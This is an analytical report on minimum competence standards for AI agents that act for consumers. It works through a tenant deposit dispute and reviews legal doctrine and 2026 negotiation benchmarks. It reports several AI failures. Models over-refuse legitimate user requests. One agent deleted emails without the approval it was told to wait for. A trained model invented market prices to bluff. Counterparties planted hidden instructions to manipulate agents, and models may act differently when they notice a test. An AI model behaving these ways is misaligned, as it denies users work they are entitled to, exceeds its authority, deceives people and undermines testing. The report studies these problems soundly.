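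This pattern has a practical reason. A secret commission is wrong whether the agent is buying a television or settling a hospital bill, so one rule covers both. What counts as careful work depends on the task, so someone who knows deposit disputes has to list what careful work on them requires. That takes more effort, but a common consumer task probably needs only a short list.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

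Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard takes a different approach and judges how a developer designed the agent. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity, in which people form plans that fit together and respond to each other as they carry them out. Yao does not think that AI systems truly share plans with their users. The idea is that users behave as though they do, so the design should prevent the agent's plan from drifting away from the user's. A developer would have to make four commitments:

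- Before a high-risk action, the agent describes what it is about to do and obtains the user's approval. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects a third party, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- When a user might rely on the agent's recommendation for an important decision, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During a long task, the agent checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, especially when it enters a sensitive area.
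- The developer or the company running the agent keeps tamper-evident logs.

A court can look for these features in the agent's code, interface and logs, which Yao thinks is easier for judges than assessing the quality of a model's output. Some products already have parts of the design, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can require approval before they run commands or use the network. Those approvals are triggered by technical actions, and Yao wants similar checks at legally important moments, such as a large payment or the publication of a factual claim about someone.

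In the deposit dispute, the agent would normally have had to ask the tenant before accepting $400, but the tenant had left it free to settle. Yao would let users relax the confirmation requirement if their choice is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A general permission given before any offer existed probably does not meet that test. The American Law Institute's Restatement has a comparable rule for consent to disloyal conduct. The agent must disclose the important facts that it knows or should know, and the consent must cover a specific act or a type of act that the principal could expect. If the same rule applied to careless work, permission to settle would not excuse an agent that had a lease in its files but never told the tenant its terms.

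Existing law may also offer some support for confirmation. Greenwood cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, under which a user may be able to undo a mistaken transaction if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake. Greenwood treats this rule as a minimum that contract terms cannot remove, but notes that whether it applies depends on the state and the facts. The rule would probably not help the tenant much, because the agent accepted $400 deliberately and its mistake was in how it prepared.

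The main weakness of Yao's standard is that an agent can have every required feature and still do poor work. Without opening the lease, the deposit agent could have asked the tenant to approve $400, cited the landlord's email as its source, confirmed that it was still trying to recover the deposit and logged all of this. The tenant might well have agreed. The standard is therefore better at preventing unauthorised deals than incompetent ones.

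The definition of high risk is also very broad. Every message to the landlord affects a third party, so on a literal reading the agent would need permission to send each one. Yao acknowledges that users may approve requests out of habit, that warnings about uncertainty may overwhelm them, and that frequent checks may tempt them to bypass the process. Nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or the behaviour of real users. The standard would work better if the agent asked less often and explained more each time.

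### Should the floor rise with the stakes?

The care a person should take generally depends on what could go wrong, and several proposals for AI agents follow this principle. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that a duty of loyalty is especially important in fields such as finance and healthcare. Consumer Reports' standard for AI financial products requires them to give consistent and accurate results in varied conditions, let consumers override actions taken on their behalf, and put consumers' financial interests first.

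A task's stakes differ from its difficulty. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* rates an account inquiry as medium, a purchase as medium to high, and a return as high. The purchase involves financial risk and needs robust confirmation. The return rates higher mainly because the agent has to apply conditions, such as a time limit, and coordinate with the shop and the delivery company. Developers should do more testing before release when a task is difficult, and the agent should check with the user more when the stakes are high.

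Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the opinion in the tugboat case, later proposed that a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose reading the lease costs 5 cents and has a one-in-five chance of leading to another $300 for the tenant. The expected benefit is $60, so the agent should read it. Asking the tenant to approve the settlement takes a few minutes, worth perhaps $2. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the tenant would refuse and eventually recover another $300, asking is worth $30. But if the agent is starting a $10 subscription that the user can cancel for free within two weeks, a mistake might cause only $1 of inconvenience. If the chance of a mistake is one in ten, asking first is worth only 10 cents, so the agent should subscribe and tell the user.

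The size of the harm in this formula should be the irreversible loss, which may differ a lot from the price. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. No money changed hands, but a deleted email may be impossible to replace. Waiting can also cause irreversible loss. If the landlord's offer expires at midnight and the tenant is unreachable, asking for approval could lose the settlement, which is another reason to agree on limits in advance.

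Losses that look small can also be serious. A $1,200 deposit might be most of a tenant's savings, and the provider may have no way of knowing. If an agent loses its users an average of $250 in each of 100,000 disputes a year, they lose $25 million in total. The provider should use that total to decide how thoroughly to test the agent, and consider the loss to each tenant when deciding when to ask for that tenant's approval. Higher stakes can justify extra steps, such as having a person review the settlement, but low stakes rarely justify skipping the basic ones, since reading a lease costs the same few cents whether the deposit is $300 or $3,000.

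## How do current agents perform when process and result are scored separately?

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) gives an AI agent one score for how it worked and another for what it obtained for its user. This resembles the two-part *Strickland* test for lawyers, although the researchers based it on professional representatives in general. Other recent tests of agents that represent people score only the conduct, only the result, or combine the two into one score.

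### What share of the available value did the agent win?

In the marketplace task, an agent tries to buy one product for a user who will pay up to a private limit. The seller's agent has its own, lower private limit and always opens with a price above the buyer's limit. In the calendar task, another person's agent opens by requesting a meeting at a time when the user is busy. The user's agent knows how much the user likes each time slot, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other side's preferences are the exact reverse. At least three slots are free on both calendars. In both tasks, the agents have at most ten rounds to agree.

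The result score, called outcome optimality, is the share of the bargaining range that the agent won for its user. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, write out the formula for a purchase:

share won = (buyer's limit − price paid) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, a price of $90 scores 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A price of $60 scores 1, and a price of $100 or more scores 0. The meeting formula uses the user's ratings of the slots when both sides are free. If the user rates those slots 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, booking the one rated 0.5 scores (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.43.

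Researchers can calculate these scores because they set both sides' limits themselves. In the deposit dispute, nobody knows the landlord's limit. If the tenant would have accepted $300 and the landlord would have paid up to $900, the $400 settlement scores about 0.17. If the landlord would have stopped at $450, the same settlement scores about 0.67. The formula also doesn't account for what the landlord owes under the lease. If the landlord owes the whole $1,200 but refuses to pay more than $450, a $450 settlement gets a perfect score.

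The tasks are simpler than real bargaining in other ways too. Every task has a possible agreement, so the agent never has to recognise when to walk away. The first proposal is always unacceptable, whereas a real landlord's first offer may be fair. And the reversed preferences rule out a meeting time that suits both people, which real meetings often have.

### Scoring the work against a reasonable agent

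To separate skill from luck, Microsoft Research wrote a fixed procedure that chooses what a competent representative would do at each point in the task. This "reasonable agent" gathers the relevant information before acting, opens with the best position for the user, and concedes only after exhausting better options. The process score, called due diligence, is the fraction of the tested agent's choices that match the reasonable agent's.

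The procedure compares each choice with a written policy precise enough for a computer to apply. It avoids hindsight by evaluating each choice on the situation at that moment, not on the final price. *Strickland* also requires judges to avoid hindsight, though they find it harder to do.

But the procedure allows only one way of bargaining. Suppose a tenant's agent reads the lease and opens at $900, a figure it can fully justify, because it expects this landlord to stop replying if it demands all $1,200. That could be a sound tactic, yet the agent would lose marks for not opening with the most favourable position. Courts allow lawyers a wide range of reasonable strategies because more than one approach can be sound. A low score therefore shows that an agent departed from the prescribed approach, which is weaker evidence of deficient work than it may seem.

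Averaging can also make the score too generous. An agent that skips the lease and then makes nine sensible bargaining moves would score 0.9. In *Rompilla v. Beard*, the defense lawyers worked hard, but their failure to read one file made their performance deficient. A minimum standard for AI agents would need to treat essential steps as pass or fail, and leave the bargaining moves out of the score or give them much less weight.

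Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, a guide to the released code, describes due diligence more narrowly, as whether the agent verified information before acting, which is closer to what went wrong in the deposit dispute. The code also reports whether the agent completed the task and whether it protected confidential information.

### Four combinations

Microsoft Research divides each score at 0.5 and names the four combinations. This table adds a last column showing how each combination would fare under the two-part test for lawyers.

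| Name | Process score | Result score | Under the two-part test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | Competent work and a good result |
| Lucky | Below 0.5 | 0.5 or more | Deficient work, but no obvious harm |
| Ineffective | 0.5 or more | Below 0.5 | A bad result, but no deficient work |
| Negligent | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Deficient work and a bad result, with the link between them still unproven |

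Only a negligent agent has both poor work and a poor result, and even this combination does not establish prejudice. Prejudice depends on what competent work would have achieved, but the result score compares the deal with the best one possible. Suppose a careless agent pays $98 in the example above, which scores 0.05. If the seller was so stubborn that a competent agent would have paid $97, the carelessness cost the user one dollar.

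A good result by this measure does not rule out harm to the user either. If a "lucky" agent scores 0.55 through careless work when competent work would have scored 0.95, it has cost its user $16.

The deposit agent would get a low process score. For the same work, it would count as negligent if the landlord's limit was $900 and lucky if the limit was $450.

### The results of May 2026

Microsoft Research tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A copy of Gemini 3 Flash always played the other side, so differences in the scores reflected the agent being tested.

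All four models reached an agreement in nearly every task. In the calendar task, they were robust in 63% (GPT-4.1) to 90% (Gemini 3 Flash) of tasks. Some of those successes were probably modest, because the average meeting time was closer to the other side's ideal than to the user's. In the failure most similar to settling a deposit dispute without opening the lease, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposed time without checking the calendar and double-booked its user.

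The marketplace results were much worse. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of tasks because it neither gathered information nor argued for its user. The three newer models were ineffective in roughly 90% of tasks, where they bargained diligently but gave the seller almost everything.

Causation would be hard to prove on these figures. A user whose GPT-4.1 agent was negligent would want to argue that a diligent agent would have got a better price. But against the same seller, the diligent models won half or more of the bargaining range in at most about 10% of tasks. The user would therefore lose under a more-likely-than-not rule if they had to prove that diligent work would have won half the range. Whether they would win under *Strickland*'s lower threshold is unclear. A smaller improvement might be easier to prove and could still be worth money.

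Some of the poor work was easy to correct. When the researchers told the agents to consult every available source and push for the best outcome, GPT-5.4's average result rose by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. A provider could add such an instruction with almost no effort, so omitting it would be hard to defend for a model that responds to it. Even with the instruction, however, the results were still well short of good.

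Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* also included tasks in which the other side tried to manipulate the agent. In the meeting-scheduling tasks, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to deal with such a counterparty, and the other three models ended up with much worse meeting times. The tactics that worked included appeals to authority, claims about what other people do, fear of loss and hidden instructions, according to the benchmark's online summary.

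*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study of a simulated market, had already found that agents tend to accept early offers. Every model favored the first proposal so strongly that responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Some agents accepted the first proposal up to 93% of the time.

### Why did GPT-4.1 do so much better in August?

Three months later, GPT-4.1 looked like a good negotiator. Hua and colleagues, who had all worked on SocialReasoning-Bench, adapted its two tasks for a training method they call SocialRL. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter language model and compared it with several OpenAI models. The table shows the average share of the bargaining range each model won in August 2026.

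| Model | Marketplace | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.804 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.767 | 0.573 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.727 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.702 |
| Small model before training | 0.174 | 0.301 |
| Small model after training on the task | 0.838 | 0.540 |

In May, GPT-4.1 had scored close to zero in the marketplace. Hua and colleagues used three opponents where the earlier test used one, and they do not explain why the scores differ. More lenient sellers or changes to the task might explain the difference. With a pass mark of 0.5, GPT-4.1 would have failed in May and passed easily in August. A minimum result therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the opponent and the conditions.

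The August figures also don't include a process score. GPT-4.1 may have worked more carefully in the new version of the task ("robust" in the earlier test's terms), or it may have been just as careless and faced sellers who conceded anyway ("lucky").

The training results are more informative about what providers can do. Before training, the small model's average opening offer was 96% of the most its user would pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed the user's limit or budget. After training, it opened at 36% of the limit and almost never revealed that limit. In another task, based on Craigslist adverts, the model represented a buyer who hoped to pay $209 for an item listed at $275. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250 and settled at $190.

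Training the small model on the calendar task reduced the share of games that ended in a meeting from 92% to 74%, but raised the share in which the user got the best possible time from 16% to 38%. The 92% and 16% figures come from a version already trained on the marketplace. A provider that counted only completed bookings would have seen the change as a decline.

If a model this small can learn to stop revealing its user's limit, a provider that sells a much larger one can hardly claim that the problem is beyond current technology. But skill at one task did not reliably carry over to others. Training on the marketplace raised the small model's Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502, since both tasks are about price, while training on meetings cut it to 0.167. An agent that books meetings well may therefore be a poor choice for recovering a deposit, which supports setting a separate minimum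 standard for each kind of task.

The model also learned to bluff. In an early stage of the Craigslist training, when it imitated examples, the share of its messages that cited market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The task supplied no market data, so the model had made up some of those prices. Later training rewarded only the final price, which gave the model no reason to stop. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation. It also shows a risk of judging agents by results alone, because a successful lie raises the score.

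### How many agreements involved a breach of duty?

Liu designed SovereignNegotiation-Bench to catch misconduct that a good price can hide. It has 252 situations in 18 kinds of negotiation, including the return of a security deposit. The agent faces each situation under seven tactics, such as false urgency or a low opening offer, for a total of 1,764 scenarios.

A program checks the log of each negotiation for five duties. An agent breaches loyalty by agreeing to terms worse than the user's limit. It breaches its authority by making a deal or sharing a document without the approval it needed. It breaches confidentiality by revealing sensitive facts, weaknesses in the user's position or the user's limit. The other two duties are candour, which covers reporting offers accurately to the user, and diligence, which covers asking for a supervisor when a company refuses to change its position. The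 main score, "faithful success", requires the right outcome with no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu reports candour and diligence separately.

The main score leaves out diligence, much as other projects neglect care, but the design partly makes up for this. The scripted counterparty raises its maximum offer when the agent produces relevant evidence, and often raises it again when the agent asks for a supervisor. Simple programs that bargained in fixed steps and did neither succeeded in 13% to 15% of scenarios, while a careful program that did both succeeded in 92%. Liu wrote the careful program with some knowledge of how the scenarios label documents, so 92% is more of a ceiling than a fair target.

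In scores from about September 2026, the 17 openly available models achieved faithful success in 6% to 75% of scenarios. The best was Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, but 18% of its agreements still involved a breach, compared with 48% for all the models together. In 29% of the agreements that involved a breach, the terms were still better than the user's limit. A client in that position would have a good argument on the first part of the *Strickland* test but would need further evidence for the second.

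Most models respected the user's limit more often than they kept it secret. They revealed it in 2% to 80% of negotiations but accepted terms worse than the limit in only 1% to 26%. When companies refused to move, the agents asked for a supervisor in 56% of cases, although doing so would always have helped. Hidden instructions in the other side's messages cut the average success rate by 12 percentage points, more than any other tactic. False urgency and invented legal limits had almost no effect.

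Because the counterparty follows fixed rules, Liu could measure the effect of a single mistake. The careful program normally won 0.70 of the value available above the user's limit. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit and changed nothing else, that share fell to zero. With two language models, the same kind of sentence reduced the share by about 0.3 in cases where the model had not already revealed the limit. This is much better evidence that the mistake caused the loss than a bad result alone.

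That precision requires an artificial opponent, which offers exactly the user's limit as soon as it learns it and never moves again. Liu notes that language models playing the other side often fail to exploit such information, so a slip today may do less harm in practice. However, the program detects disclosures by matching particular words and numbers, so it misses an agent that only hints at the limit.

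The deposit agent's failure to open the lease would not show up in this test because the prompt summarises every document, though an agent could still fail to use the lease. SocialReasoning-Bench is more useful here because its agents have to look for information themselves.

### Loyal agents and unhelpful ones

An agent could avoid every breach of confidentiality by refusing to say anything. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, June 2026) tests for this with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells an agent for phone disputes. In most of the conversations, the other side tries to make the agent reveal a secret or give in. For example, a car buyer offers $11,500 and threatens to walk away, hoping the agent will reveal that the seller is in a hurry. In others, the agent's own user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of the user's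 notes, and the agent fails only if it refuses.

Li and Shi ran 36 of the conversations on 13 models, each with three sets of instructions. Nine models failed less than 20% of the time, but GPT-5-mini failed 54% of the time, GPT-5 71% and Qwen3.5-27B 75%. These three failed almost entirely by refusing legitimate requests, and they leaked information in only 3% of conversations. If the test had measured only leaks, they would have ranked among the safest models.

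PrincipalBench therefore tests for both kinds of failure under the first part of the two-part test, leaks and refusals, but it does not test the second part, because it does not measure what harm either did to the user. Its judgements are also less certain than Liu's. Language models decided whether the agent had failed. Three of them agreed perfectly on 60 conversations, but Li and Shi had chosen those because the right answer was clear. On less clear conversations from a small model that Li and Shi had trained, two judges agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

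Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for agents to follow, such as treating the other side as a hostile stranger and refusing without saying what they are withholding. The rules helped some models, but the three that refused too much did worse. GPT-5-mini's failure rate rose from 44% to 76%, GPT-5's from 63% to 71% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 72% to 79%. When Liu gave the same rules to another model, it revealed fewer secrets but reached a deal in 26% of its negotiations instead of 59%, and its rate of faithful success fell by 7 points. A provider that added the rules to meet a confidentiality standard might leave many tenants with no settlement at all.

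Anthropic has described a related conflict. According to Li and Shi, the company trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents, then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. It removed the training from Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Li and Shi conclude that such trade-offs are inherent in the goal of loyalty. Their experiments only weakly support that broad claim, since they trained only small models and did not try every method. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that a minimum standard measuring only one duty can push providers into failing another.

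### Do these findings hold for newer models?

Many of the scores come from models that providers have since replaced. GPT-4.1, which produced the most striking figure, was already old when Microsoft Research tested it. Liu used models with at most 120 billion parameters and ran them with reasoning off or low so that all would answer in the same format. A paid service built on a leading commercial model would probably do better.

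GPT-5.5 appears to be the newest model with published results on the two Microsoft tasks, and it won nearly the whole bargaining range in the August marketplace. Later models may match or beat that, but no process scores for them seem to be available as of December 2026, even though Microsoft's *Social Reasoning Bench* provides the code for free, with instructions for testing any model.

*CoworkerBench* (November 2026) tests agents, including OpenAI's Astra 6.2, as colleagues in a simulated organisation. Some of its checks require the agent to act, and others require it to hold back. When nine models reasoned for longer, their pass rate rose from 82.1% to 87.5% on the first kind, but only from 72.1% to 74.9% on the second. The three strongest configurations still failed 31.4% of the checks on keeping confidences, compared with 8.3% of all other checks.

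The comparison with a deposit dispute is loose, because these agents were not bargaining and only 36 checks concerned confidences. It still suggests that the findings about leaked limits may stay relevant longer than those about weak bargaining. A newer agent would be more likely to read the lease and demand a fair sum, but it might still tell the landlord how little the tenant would accept.

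## How could anyone verify that an agent meets the minimum?

A reviewer can wait for a user to complain and then read the log of that dispute, or test the agent before anyone relies on it. Criminal courts use the first approach for defence lawyers, and King concluded that it cannot secure competent defence.

Part of King's evidence came from Ohio, where public defenders looked for good claims by interviewing every new prisoner who had been convicted at trial. About one interview in ten led to further investigation, and about one in ten of those investigations led to a petition, or roughly twenty petitions a year. Experienced lawyers argued these cases, and the state courts still rejected almost all of them. King also doubted that dropping the requirement to prove harm would be enough, because very few errors are bad for every client in every case. Such errors are easier to identify for a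 single routine task. For example, not reading the lease is nearly always a mistake in a deposit dispute, so a tester can check for it in advance.

Testing before release protects people who would never complain, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that they lost money. But it relies on disputes the tester imagines rather than the real ones that lead to complaints. The two approaches can improve each other if the provider adds every new kind of failure that users report to its next round of tests.

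### What public defence does besides reviewing complaints

Prosecutors in Michigan argued that there was no systemic problem with defence lawyers because few ineffectiveness claims succeeded. Reformers pointed to other evidence, such as how often appeals uncovered sentencing errors and how many innocent people had lost ineffectiveness claims before they were exonerated. They persuaded a state advisory commission, and in 2013 Michigan created a permanent body to set minimum standards for matters such as training, client interviews and investigation.

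Many states also require lawyers to have a certain amount of experience before taking serious cases. Such a rule could have kept Harrison Cronic's inexperienced lawyer from defending a large fraud case alone.

Workload limits are meant for lawyers who know what to do but have no time to do it. Guidelines from 1973 allowed 150 felony cases a year, or 13.9 hours per case according to the ABA Journal. For the *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023), 33 practitioners estimated how long competent work takes. They used the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. They settled on 35 hours for a low-level felony, or 59 such cases a year. The researchers also drew on 17 earlier studies of particular jurisdictions, according to SMU's *Using the National Public Defense Workload Study*. By the new standards, public defenders in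 Los Angeles had at least 4,160 hours of work a year, about twice what a full-time job allows, according to the civil liberties group ACLU SoCal. Washington State has since begun phasing in a limit of 47 felonies or 120 misdemeanours a year.

The 35-hour figure is an expert opinion about how long the work should take, not evidence that clients get better results when their lawyers have fewer cases. Better evidence exists on how defence is organised. James Anderson and Paul Heaton studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where about one defendant in five got a salaried public defender more or less at random and the others got private lawyers appointed by the court. The public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%. A multi-year study examined the Bronx Defenders, a New York office that For The Defense credits with pioneering "holistic defense", in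 which lawyers work with social workers and other specialists. Their clients received shorter sentences than comparable defendants but were convicted just as often. Both studies compared whole offices, with their own pay, staff and supervision, so neither can show what a workload limit achieves by itself.

A provider can limit the computing an AI agent uses on each dispute, much as a county limits a lawyer's hours. A provider that charges $3 might stop the agent after ten steps. But a minimum amount of computing would be a poor standard, because an agent can use a lot of computing without opening the lease. Testers can instead check directly whether the agent took the required steps.

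### How many test runs are enough?

Suppose a test run counts as a failure if the agent breaks any rule in the written policy for its task. If the agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the tester can rule out with 95% confidence any failure rate for which that chance is below 5%, which means any rate above about 3/n. Thirty clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, and it takes about 300 to show that it is below 1%.

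A test that allows no failures can reject good agents. An agent that fails in one dispute out of 200 fails half as often as a 1% limit allows, but it would probably fail at least once in 299 runs. A longer test can allow some failures and still show that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
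|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 10 | About 1,700 | 76% |

The tester also has to count every attempt. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, so a provider that secretly ran the test 14 times would have an even chance of passing at least once.

The runs must also differ from one another. If the tester uses ten leases 30 times each, the 300 runs provide a lot of evidence about how the agent handles those ten leases, but much less about how it handles the thousands of others that tenants have signed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical methods for this problem in February 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the methods distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the test is meant to represent, and that the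 two need different calculations.

### What an average can hide

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are random, it has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸). Someone who gives it one errand a week will probably see a failure within two months.

Another agent with the same average might succeed every time on nine disputes out of ten and fail every time on the tenth. This agent is easier to deal with, because the provider can find out which disputes it gets wrong and decline them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy scores cannot distinguish these two agents. Testers have to run each task several times to tell them apart.

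In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Accuracy improved a lot over that period, but reliability improved only a little. Agents that could complete a task often failed on another try, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Models newer than those in the study, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, may be more reliable, but a higher accuracy score would not establish that.

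Failures can also be concentrated among one kind of user. An agent that fails in 500 of 10,000 deposit disputes has a success rate of 95%. But if 500 of the disputes involve leases in Spanish, and the agent fails in 300 of those, it fails 60% of the time for tenants with Spanish leases and about 2% of the time for everyone else.

A random sample of 300 disputes would include only about 15 Spanish leases. Even if the agent handled all 15 well, its failure rate for that group could be as high as 18%. To show that the rate is below 1% for every group, the tester needs about 300 clean runs for each, so every added group makes testing more expensive. A provider could save money by certifying the agent for English leases only, as long as it turns other tenants away or tells them that nobody has tested the agent on leases like theirs.

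Evaluators also need to assess serious failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

### Why might an agent pass and still do poor work?

The test may be too easy or wrong. A tester might supply a clean, typed lease when real tenants upload crooked photographs with a page missing. Someone who knows deposit disputes should help write the tasks, and *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) recommends the same for agent tests generally. Marking schemes also contain mistakes. One of the two tests Rabanser and colleagues used, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and the agents scored significantly better once those tasks were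 removed.

A provider may also train its agent on the test. If the test always hides the key clause on page 12, the agent can learn to look at page 12. Keeping the tasks secret helps, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* does this by running volunteers' models in a closed environment on data that the developers have not seen. Its first tasks are in image analysis, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), so it does not yet offer a test for a deposit agent. Secrecy is also harder when a commercial agent runs on its provider's computers, because the provider can record each task. A tester could therefore generate new disputes for every round, changing the leases, the sums and the landlord's behaviour.

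An AI agent could behave differently during a test without anyone having planned it. Volkswagen did this deliberately, selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Developers, including Anthropic, have reported that language models sometimes write during a test that the situation looks artificial. An agent might then follow the required steps more carefully with a scripted landlord than with a real one. Testers can make this less likely by opening ordinary accounts and posing as tenants, with a colleague playing the landlord. They can also compare test results with real work. If the agent read the lease in all 300 tests but in only 90% of real disputes, the test results are not a good guide to how it handles real disputes.

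Finally, the agent may change after it passes. The provider can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools without the user noticing. A certificate should therefore name the exact version tested and lapse when the provider makes a substantial change. Repeating the full test after every small edit would be costly, but a short test can miss infrequent failures. A test of thirty disputes would very probably expose an update that made the agent fail 10% of the time, but would miss a 1% failure rate about three times in four. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend retesting agents whose providers have changed nothing, because the websites and databases that agents use keep changing.

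### Checking real work without exposing users

Reviewers can catch many of these problems by sampling logs of real disputes. If a provider handles 100,000 disputes a year, checking 300 random logs a month would quickly reveal a common failure. It would also let strangers read the papers of 3,600 tenants a year, including their leases, bank details and reasons for needing money. The logs would also contain the details of landlords, who never signed up for the service.

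The provider could ask tenants for consent, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could remove names and account numbers, but the address in a lease is often enough to identify the tenant. A better option is to let software check every log where it is stored and give the auditor only the results, plus a small sample to verify by hand. Researchers at Princeton University describe a version in which a language model compares each record with a list of rules, quotes the evidence for any violation and rates its severity. On τ-bench, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The checking model also makes mistakes, so people should review some of the logs it passes as well as those it flags.

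How often to sample is unsettled. In its summary of Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST (2026) lists open questions, including how often to monitor, how monitoring relates to auditing, and how to combine automated and human checks.

Tenants should be able to see the log of their own dispute. Many would not read it, but a tenant unhappy with a $400 settlement could check whether the agent ever opened the lease, or ask an adviser to check. But the log may show the least the tenant would have accepted, and the landlord may ask for a copy if the dispute later goes to court. The longer the provider keeps the log, the more harm a data breach could do. It seems a reasonable compromise to keep the log until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed, and then delete it.

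### Who should do the checking?

The provider has to do the first round of testing, because nobody else has access to the agent that early. But it also chooses the tasks and profits from a good result, so users have little reason to trust its word alone.

An independent auditor can keep the test tasks secret and compare providers. But a provider that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors and requiring them to publish failed tests along with passes.

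Insurers have their own money at stake. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) observes that test results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, certification and regulatory compliance. An insurer could charge less to cover an agent that reliably reads leases. But the insurer saves money only when the agent's reliability prevents claims that would have succeeded. Tenants who never realise that their agent was careless, or who cannot prove their loss, cost the insurer nothing. An insurer would therefore focus more on conspicuous errors, such as unauthorised payments, than on poor settlements that tenants may not notice.

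A regulator can demand records and take a product off the market, but it needs specialist staff and may move slowly. Regulators already examine how banks use AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework for its examiners that covers testing, performance monitoring, audit records and independent challenge, with risk tiers for agents. OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, as several American agencies now do. The framework applies to systems that banks use in their own business, and a deposit agent from a small software company has no comparable supervisor.

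A sensible division would have the provider do routine testing, an independent auditor handle the secret tasks and the sample of live work, and a regulator inspect both. Verification has to be cheap for a $3 service, which is another reason to keep the list of required steps short.

### What do the standards of 2026 require?

As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have set a minimum level of competence for agents that act for consumers, and its standards are mostly voluntary. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme for agents, launched in February, that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on security and identity.

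Most of the work on agents that followed has also been about security. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, open for comment until 18 December. Security overlaps with competence when, for example, an agent obeys instructions hidden in a landlord's letter. But the deposit agent could satisfy every security requirement, since it had permission to settle and nobody attacked it.

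NIST's work on testing comes closer to addressing competence. Its January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose, run and report tests of language models and agents, but it does not set a pass mark. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to add repeated runs and worst-case reporting. They also wanted evaluators to say whether a person will review the agent's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent that acts alone. NIST seems not to have issued a final version yet. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agent tests from its own guidance because they raise extra problems such as reliability. It referred readers to the NIST draft and to Rabanser and colleagues.

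Some official work also addresses what happens after an agent fails. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people that covered malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. It leaves to future work how to collect evidence and how to divide responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be appropriately accurate and to keep logs. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, but an agent that helps a tenant recover a deposit does not clearly fall under any use on the list.

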